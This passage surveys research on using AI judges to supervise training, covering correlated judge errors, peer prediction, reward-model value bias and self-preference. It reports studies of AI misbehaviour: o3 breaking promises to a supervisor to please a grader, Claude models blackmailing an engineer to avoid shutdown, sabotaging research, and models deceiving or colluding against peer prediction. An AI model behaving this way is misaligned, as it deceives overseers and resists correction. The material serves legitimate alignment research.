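The three-flat calculation has a counterpart for judges. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the correct diagnoses. In the simplest case, three judges each call an answer good (+1) or bad (−1). Suppose the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, each is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and their errors are independent.

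A judge's *edge* is the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The product of two verdicts on the same answer is +1 if the judges agree and −1 if they don't. The first two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. They disagree the other 26%, so the product averages 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, which equals the product of their edges, 0.8 × 0.6. By the same rule, the average is 0.32 for the first and third judges and 0.24 for the second and third.

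A developer can calculate these three averages from the verdicts alone and recover the first judge's edge from them:

edge of judge 1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

An edge of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the other two edges, 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 80% and 70%. The formula is the same as for the three flats, except that it multiplies instead of adding and takes a square root instead of halving.

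Dawid and Skene's full method also allows a judge to have different error rates on good and bad answers. It alternates between estimating the right answers from the verdicts and estimating each judge's error rates from those answers, until the estimates stop changing much.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Three judges who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as the original three. To choose between the two solutions, the developer has to assume that the judges do better than chance. This is safe for most judges and tasks, but the developer can't verify it from the verdicts. It is least safe for the hardest questions, where a judge may be wrong more often than right.

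Independence is a much stronger assumption. Geometry guarantees that each measurement of the flats is a sum of two errors, but with judges, the average is a product of two edges only if knowing one judge's mistakes doesn't help predict another's. The table shows two ways this can fail. In the second row, all three judges give the same wrong verdict on a tenth of the answers and behave as before on the rest. In the third, judges 2 and 3 are copies of one model.

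| Situation | True accuracy of judges 1, 2 and 3 | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| Shared blind spot on a tenth of answers | 81%, 72%, 63% | 90%, 83%, 74% |
| Judges 2 and 3 identical | 90%, 70%, 70% | 66%, 100%, 100% |

The blind spot makes every judge less accurate, but their estimated accuracy stays the same or rises because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. The copies distort the estimates more. They always agree with each other, so they appear perfect, and the only good judge appears mediocre because it disagrees with them.

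A fourth judge makes some of these failures detectable. Four judges form six pairs, so four edges must account for six averages. If no set of edges fits all six, the errors can't be independent. But if the four judges are equally accurate and share a blind spot, all six averages rise by the same amount. A higher common accuracy then fits them perfectly, so the test doesn't detect the blind spot.

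### Nine judges with about two votes

Measuring how far real judges depart from independence requires an answer key. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. In the main experiment, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer.

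For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 if both always err on the same items. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

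As k grows, the result approaches 1 / φ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The first five are worth 1.96.

Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, a second set of sentence pairs; on AlphaNLI, where a judge picks the more plausible of two explanations; and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt. The last column estimates how well a majority vote would have done if the same judges had erred independently.

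| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

In three of the four tests, the best judge alone beat the panel, but a developer needs an answer key to identify that judge. In the main experiment, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

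Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI models and 0.389 between models from different developers. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. This fits the experiment by Yue and Vance in which a jury of models from different developers kept its members' blind spot for former states. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

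Judges may fail on the same items simply because those items are hard. Kohli tried to allow for this by sorting items by how much the human annotators disagreed, which explained only 7% of the shortfall from 94%, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. Human disagreement may not capture what is hard for a language model, so the true share could be larger. The answer key is also debatable for sentence pairs on which people were divided, but the judges had even fewer effective votes on RewardBench, which has more definite answers. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested with stronger ones, whose errors may be more or less correlated.

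Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method on the panel. On the main test it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

### What outside calibration adds

If the judges' errors may be related in any way, their verdicts alone give no information about how many answers are good. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this in one line. The observed pattern of verdicts is a mixture of the pattern for good answers and the pattern for bad ones. The data can't rule out that these two patterns are identical, and if they are, any share of good answers from 0% to 100% would produce the same verdicts. Assuming that good answers get at least as many favourable votes as bad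 ones doesn't help, because identical patterns satisfy that too.

This is a worst case, and few people would believe that good judges' verdicts have nothing to do with quality. But the belief that they track quality has to rest on something other than the verdicts. Chen and colleagues propose checking each judge on a sample with known answers and using only a minimum accuracy from that check. In their example, which had language models flag toxic text, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of 1,000 expert-labeled items. It caught 79.5% of the toxic items and passed 87.1% of the others.

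These last two figures can be treated as minimums to put limits on the share of toxic items. If GPT-4 flags at least 79.5% of toxic items, and it flagged 56.2% of all items, then at most 0.562 / 0.795 = 70.7% of the items are toxic. If it passes at least 87.1% of harmless items, and it passed 43.8% of all items, then at most 0.438 / 0.871 = 50.3% are harmless, so at least 49.7% are toxic. The true share was 65.0%. After allowing for chance in the sample used to check the judges, the range widens to 46.8–74.4%.

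The researchers also had verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, both less accurate than GPT-4. Adding them didn't narrow the range, because without independence the weaker judges could not add to what GPT-4's verdicts had established. Storing only the number of votes for each item widened the original range to between 34.8% and 73.1%, because a vote from GPT-4 then counted the same as one from Claude-2.

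These bounds hold however the judges' errors are related, but they require the judges to be at least as accurate on new items as on the sample. That requirement may fail in training, because a judge may miss more errors as the policy improves.

### Alarms from disagreement

Two judges may agree because they share a mistake, but if they give different verdicts on the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) use this fact to build a test that needs neither an answer key nor independent judges. The developer sets a minimum accuracy for every type of verdict. A program then checks whether any possible answer key would let every judge meet those minimums, and raises an alarm if none would.

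The example uses 25 comparisons between two models' answers. One grader preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. The graders were GPT-4 and a vote among the benchmark's creators. An answer key could divide the 25 items among the three verdicts in 351 ways, counting only how many items get each verdict.

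Suppose the developer requires both graders to be right on at least 70% of the items of each type. A grader can't be right about more ties than it called, and one grader called only three, so both can meet the requirement only if 70% of the true ties is at most three. The same limit applies to the other types. Taking the smaller of the two graders' totals for each type gives 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17. For both graders to meet the requirement, 70% of the 25 items would have to be at most 17, but it is 17.5. No answer key can satisfy the requirement for both graders, so the alarm goes off.

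Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above 46% would trigger the alarm in this example, but the totals do not support a figure that low. The key could contain 6 wins for the first answer, 15 for the second and 4 ties. The first grader could then be right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, respectively, and the second on 4, 15 and 3, so both could score at least two-thirds on every type. The alarm is therefore weaker here than the paper suggests, though the method is sound.

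If the alarm is calculated correctly and the questions have correct answers, it never goes off while all the judges meet the requirement. It doesn't show which judge is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel also points out that comparing totals misses some disagreements. Two judges could each call 10 first-answer wins and 10 ties without agreeing on any item, and only a version that compares them item by item would detect this.

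The same reasoning applies to people. Human experts agreed on about 80% of the comparisons in this benchmark. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from experts' votes should report the highest minimum accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow.

The alarm does not go off when the judges agree completely, whether they are all right or all wrong. It can therefore detect careless or badly matched judges, but not an error that all the judges share. Training the judges to agree with each other would also disable the alarm without necessarily making them more accurate.

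### Peer prediction

Economists have studied how to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. One solution is *peer prediction*, which pays each person according to how well their answer helps predict others' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Several models answer the same question. One of them is the *source*, whose answer is being scored, and another is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer:

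score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the score is about −0.7. The models take turns in each role. The expert may be a small model with little knowledge, because it only has to estimate how likely one text is after another. The hope is that an informed answer will help to predict even less informed ones, much as someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

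The main theorem assumes that the models and the expert all have the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Under this assumption, no model can expect to gain by being dishonest if the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives any model a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided the group is large and varied and the differences are limited.

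However, other ways of answering may score just as well. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert had learned to expect this, each answer would predict the others as well as before, so the scores would not change. Dawid and Skene's method has the same difficulty with judges who are mostly wrong. In both cases, something other than the answers has to rule out this possibility.

In the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one with instructions to deceive, answered questions from 85 fields. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each copy. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Training it on pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, without any answer key in the reward. Training pairs from ordinary judging worked less well,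 even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The experiment shows that the scores can separate honest from deceptive answers, but not that they can take a model beyond what its peers know. Most of the answers came from honest copies of Llama, so the group already had the necessary knowledge. Applying the same training to the ordinary model had little effect.

In tests without training, peer prediction detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. It still worked when those models were more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on the source, which increases the difference between helpful and misleading answers.

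But developers have to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The researchers recommend testing candidate experts on a few tasks with known answers, which brings back a small outside signal.

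The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. In general knowledge, then, models tended to score higher on topics where they were less accurate. This is a serious limitation, since mathematics often has answer keys and the humanities usually don't.

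The theorem protects against one lying model among honest ones, but not against a group that lies together. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

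Peer prediction can reward falsehoods even when models don't collude. It encourages honest answers, but if all the models have learned the same mistake from similar training data, an honest answer repeats that mistake and helps to predict the others' answers. A correct answer would fit the group less well, so the expert might score it lower.

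## Whether training on a grader's verdicts can improve on its values

If all the judges in a peer prediction scheme share a false belief, an answer key or an experiment could still expose it. Values are harder to check. When a judge ranks an encouraging answer above a cautious one for someone thinking of leaving a secure job, that ranking is the target of training, and no calculation shows which answer it should have preferred.

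### What would count as an error

Some bad rankings come from factual mistakes. A judge may favour encouragement because it overestimates how many new businesses survive, and better information would correct that. But a judge with accurate information may still give ambition more weight than security. This is an error only relative to some standard, such as the balance the developer intended, what the people receiving the advice would accept, or the ranking the judge would give after reasoning for longer. Some philosophers would add that there are moral truths the judge could have missed, but nobody has a verified list of them to check its rankings against.

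The standards can conflict, since a policy may move closer to what its developer intended but further from what its users want. A claim that training improved a policy's values is therefore incomplete without a stated standard. Most experiments use the developer's intentions as the standard, because researchers can write them down and test the policy against them.

It also matters whether training gives the policy the judge's values, a distorted copy of them, or the aim of pleasing the judge. Suppose the judge likes ambition but not recklessness, and nearly everyone who asks for career advice during training has savings and a plan.

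| What the policy acquired | User with savings and a plan | User with debts and no plan | Any user, if the policy expects a grader that rewards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's values | Encourages | Warns | Gives the same advice as before |
| A distorted copy ("always encourage") | Encourages | Encourages | Encourages |
| The aim of pleasing the judge | Encourages | Warns, if it expects the judge to want this | Warns |

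All three policies earn the same reward on the ordinary training cases, so the judge's scores can't distinguish them. A judge with better values would improve a policy that adopts those values. It would do less for a policy that reduces them to a crude rule. A policy that aims to please would behave well only while it expected such a judge to grade it.

### Values that graders pass on

Developers build reward models to represent human preferences, but they start from language models that already have their own tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each one scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores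 to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

To rule out differences in training data as the cause of the gap, the researchers built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Mitigating it took about 100,000 preferences or more. Even with that much data, reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

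Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying Gemma and Llama language models assign to these words. They did not train policies with the reward models, but they give the standard formula for the policy that training with a KL penalty would eventually produce. For two possible answers, it implies

new odds = starting odds × exp(difference in score / weight of the penalty)

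Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to answer "Love" or "Freedom", the reward model scores "Love" one point higher, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. Training moves the odds to exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of "Love", so the policy will answer "Love" 88% of the time. If it had started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "Freedom", it would end up answering "Love" 65% of the time. The policy's original tendencies therefore still affect the result, but less as the penalty's weight shrinks. With a weight of 0.1, the same one-point preference multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

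Experiments that train policies on a judge's verdicts find that the judge's preferences carry over to the policies. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), changing a judge's rubric gave it new preferences, and the policies trained on its verdicts adopted them, although the judge remained accurate on standard benchmarks.

A grader's preference can pass to the model being trained only if the answers being compared differ in the relevant respect. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models through training by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in their answers came from the first stage of training, when the models imitated example answers. One small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration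 after it imitated conversations with GPT-3.5, and most of this shift occurred in the first tenth of training. *Value Drifts* attributes the shift to GPT-3.5's habit of giving neutral answers. The same model became 15 points more supportive when it learned from a different set of examples.

Later preference training usually changed these stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's stance too. Similarly, a judge can pass on little of its own outlook if the eight answers it compares all share the same one.

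Their results also show how a copy can become distorted. On one standard preference dataset, an algorithm that uses a separate reward model raised support for immigration by 11 points and left opposition unchanged. DPO, which uses no reward model, raised support by 2 points and opposition by 10. The preferences were the same, so the difference came from how each algorithm used them.

### Learning to please the grader

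A policy that aims to please its grader is hard to detect, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this aim by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

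The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One set of documents described a grader that rewards a certain programming style and a user or developer who prefers the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. Neither copy saw these claims in its instructions, where it might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

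grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

Two copies are necessary because documents about a programming style may make any model use it more. If that is the only effect, both copies change equally and the gap is zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other party. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

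They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained for capability, with no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training continued. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

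In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finished tasks | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
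|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one. A developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. But whether the late version kept its promises depended much more on what it had learned about the grader, and without any documents it broke them nearly 87% of the time.

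*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, includes a more blatant case. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Reward-seeking weakens the values version of the objection in one way, since a policy that only seeks a high score has not adopted the grader's preferences. But it also makes the objection harder to answer, because even a grader with excellent values might produce a policy that behaves well only under that grader. The usual remedy is to add training cases where good behaviour and the unwanted aim lead to different actions, but this may fail because a policy that correctly predicts the grader's verdicts earns full reward on those cases too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*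 adds that training could just as plausibly produce related motives that carry different risks.

The o3 results don't establish how common this is in released models, because the saved versions had no safety training and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. On one programming style, the average grader gap was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests.

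### Written principles as an outside signal

A developer can give the grader written principles so that its verdicts depend less on its own preferences. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach as *Constitutional AI*. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles, then learned to produce the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and those choices supplied the reward. People still rated answers for helpfulness but no longer for harmfulness.

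Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is 20,000 words long. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* how the company uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as a crucial part of training whose content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

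Such a document partly answers the values version of the objection, because people wrote it and a score based on it no longer expresses only the grader's preferences. However, the grader still has to interpret it. If the principles require concern for a user's long-term welfare and respect for the user's choices, both the encouraging and the cautious career advice can satisfy them. The score then depends on how the grader balances welfare against choice. A longer document settles more of these conflicts, but Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that might arise in millions of conversations.

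Written principles can also affect what a policy infers from its training examples. A model that refuses to help forge a signature may be acting out of honesty, obedience to the law or concern for the victim, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended principles before the usual training on good behaviour. Two models then given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the principles in their documents. Explaining the principles to the policy may therefore help even if the grader stays the same.

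### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Teaching Claude Why* on a serious failure in Anthropic's models. In fictional scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it still behaved this way. They used models whose initial training predated the first report on these scenarios, so the training data could not have included descriptions of the tests.

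| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of those | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final revision | not reported | 19% |

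A model judge had selected the examples in the second row by checking that the assistant did nothing wrong. The researchers also tried selecting examples by the scores of Anthropic's reward model at the time, which worked even less well. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations, which is the failure that the values version of the objection predicts.

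To get better reasoning, the researchers included instructions about ethics when generating the answers, then removed the instructions before training. In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, so these examples were less like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer, reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and revised it to match. Without this revision, most of the benefit disappeared.

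Claude Sonnet 4 therefore wrote examples that made a model of its own kind behave much better than it did. The gain resembles the effect of selection. Claude could reason well about blackmail when shown a passage of the constitution, but it often chose blackmail when a story put it under threat. The researchers think this happened because earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use, so in unfamiliar scenarios the model fell back on patterns from its initial training, including fiction about badly behaved AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

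If that explanation is right, the training mainly extended values that the model already expressed in conversation to situations where it had not applied them. This is a real improvement by the developer's standard, but it is weaker evidence that a model can arrive at better values than any it already had. People also supplied the constitution and the added instructions, and they chose which examples to keep partly by looking at test results.

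In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

Training on close imitations of the tests led to a low misbehaviour score on those tests but didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader assessment, whereas training on the much smaller set of advice examples did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them.

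Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful summary of Anthropic's experience. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

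The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over much better than others, and their own results include a clear case of narrow learning. Their controlled comparisons are good evidence that explaining reasons helped on these tests, but weaker evidence about released models, which go through much more reinforcement learning on other tasks. The researchers say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit rewards if its training encouraged that, so the methods offer little protection against the change seen in o3.

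### What a grader would endorse on reflection

A model that rewrites an answer after rereading a principle is also deliberating, and a grader could do the same before giving a verdict. With more time, it might notice that the answer would harm someone or that it decided a similar case differently. Amplification would extend this process, and the standard would become what the grader would conclude after long reflection.

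Christiano proposes defining a procedure that turns any policy into a better one, so that good values don't have to be defined in advance. But "better" still needs a definition. In his formal version, one policy is at least as good as another if "we" are at least as happy with it in every situation likely to arise, so the comparison relies on human judgment. He acknowledges that the approach may just restate the original problem.

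Whether reflection leads to good values probably depends on the values it starts from. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared the *coherent extrapolated volition* of Claude 3 Opus with that of a typical person, meaning roughly what each would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Hubinger considered it a close call and would probably choose Claude's. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and Hubinger remains very worried about future models.

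*A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the philosopher John Rawls, gives the best-known account of how moral reflection might work. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. Any judgment or principle can be revised, so a person can end up rejecting a view they began with.

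A judge could use this method to find errors without an answer key. Suppose it endorses the principle that age shouldn't affect how seriously it takes a person's ambitions, but it consistently prefers responses that encourage 25-year-old users and caution 60-year-old ones. The conflict shows that the judge needs to change something. It could become more encouraging to older users, abandon the principle, or decide that older users have less time to recover from a financial loss, which would justify the difference. Any of these changes would make its views consistent, so consistency alone can't show which is an improvement.

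The standard objection is that values can be coherent and still bad. A person who thinks that only members of their own nation matter can adjust their principles and judgments until the two agree perfectly. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that making beliefs fit together doesn't justify them unless some of them were credible to begin with. Careful reflection might even make a bad grader worse, by removing the inconsistencies that had led it to treat some outsiders decently.

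Rawls's defenders reply that reflection should also take in rival moral theories and facts about people and society. This makes it harder for narrow prejudices to survive, because the person has to answer arguments they didn't invent. A grader could likewise consider objections from people who disagree with it, or learn what happened to those who followed the advice it preferred. But it would still judge those objections by its own values, and someone else would have to decide whether its replies were good enough.

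## What would count as a non-circular improvement

A convincing case that a policy has improved requires a gain on a measure that the grader did not supply and whose errors the grader does not share. The trained policy must also beat the untrained one when the untrained one writes many answers and the same grader picks the best. The gain must also hold on kinds of questions that training did not include.

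### What each requirement can settle

| Requirement | What a failure would suggest | Version of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on an independent measure | The scores rose but the answers did not improve | Justification |
| Better than sampling and choosing | Training only made the grader's choices cheaper to obtain | Competence |
| Gain on new kinds of question | The policy learned particular verdicts or rubric items, not a general skill | Information |

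An independent measure doesn't have to be precise. If experts pick the better of two answers only 70% of the time, but their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, enough comparisons will still show which policy is better. In the fuel gauge example, Roxanne would learn more from a rough look into the tank than from a second gauge connected to the same sensor. *Rubric Curriculum RL* used this kind of measure, with annotators preferring the trained policy's stories 70.5% of the time.

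Comparison with sampling and choosing is a strict test. In the earlier proof example, training with fixed verdicts stopped at 40% right answers, and a user can get the same 40% by discarding the untrained policy's rejected proofs. If the judge reaches a fresh verdict each time, requiring five acceptances in a row gives 97%, the same as five rounds of training. Training that only matches these figures saves users a lot of computation, but the untrained policy and the judge could already do as well together.

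A policy can beat this baseline by learning a method on questions that the judge marks correctly and using it on questions that the judge marks wrongly. It then avoids some of the judge's errors, which is impossible according to the competence version of the objection. The developer should try several numbers of samples and compare the policy with the best result, because choosing from too many answers may favour those that exploit the judge's errors.

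Testing on new kinds of question matters because a grader or its rubric may contain facts about the training questions. A gain on questions for which neither supplied any information suggests that the policy has learned a reusable skill. Such a gain is compatible with the data-processing inequality but refutes the practical conclusion people draw from it. The developer must also report results separately for each kind of question, because an average can hide losses, such as Yue and Vance's policies refusing to name former capitals.

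No test of this kind resolves the values version of the objection by itself. If the independent measure is human marking, success shows that the policy moved towards the markers' standard, so the developer has to say whose standard that is and choose markers accordingly. A policy could also pass if it behaves well only when the information it has points to a certain grader, unless the developer varies that information.

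### Why a second judge is weak evidence

Improvement measured by another language model may still be circular, even though this is the least expensive measure that looks independent. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from a stronger judge largely by misleading it. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, which is why Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

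Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured what happens when the same judge is used to improve a system and to evaluate it. They took 60 search systems from a 2024 competition and a judge called Umbrela, which rates how relevant a document is to a query. On the original systems, few of which used a model judge, people and Umbrela disagreed about which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs. When the researchers re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's ratings, disagreement rose to 18% overall and to 28% among the top 20 systems (a rank correlation of 0.44). Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's ratings but 0.68 to 0.72 by people's.

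Human ratings showed that re-sorting the results by Umbrela's ratings had improved the systems, so the gain was real. Umbrela could no longer measure that gain because the same ratings had both sorted and scored the results, which is a direct form of circularity. A trained policy only learns to approximate its judge's ratings, which might reduce the inflation in its scores, but it can also find answers that the judge overrates.

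Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that a judge's validation no longer applies once developers build the judge into their systems, because researchers checked it against people on systems built without it. According to *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, panels of judges and varied prompts have the same weakness, since developers can train systems against them too. The article concludes that only human judgment remains outside the system. That is true only if developers keep the human judgments out of training, which they don't do with those used to build a reward model.

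Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

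If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the difference is 2 places. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model gets no credit for writing well. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Naming the authors reduced this difference by only about 0.09 places.

Objective criteria don't remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own answers, although such errors were rare because 97% of its verdicts were right. A vote among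 five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, more than the eight points that a reference answer added in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

Some of the judges' apparent bias toward their own answers may be guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats four well-known experiments and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. Models tend to get hard questions wrong, and when they judge answers to those same questions, they may pick their own wrong answer at random. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. But it also finds that harmful bias persists on questions the judge itself answers badly, which are the questions where a policy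 would have to surpass its judge.

A judge's preferences can also reach another model through that model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of smaller student models on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students in pairs. To measure how much each teacher favored its own student, the researchers compared the student's win rate under that teacher with its average win rate under both teachers in the pair. A student that wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other averages 50%, so its own teacher's figure is 20% above that average.

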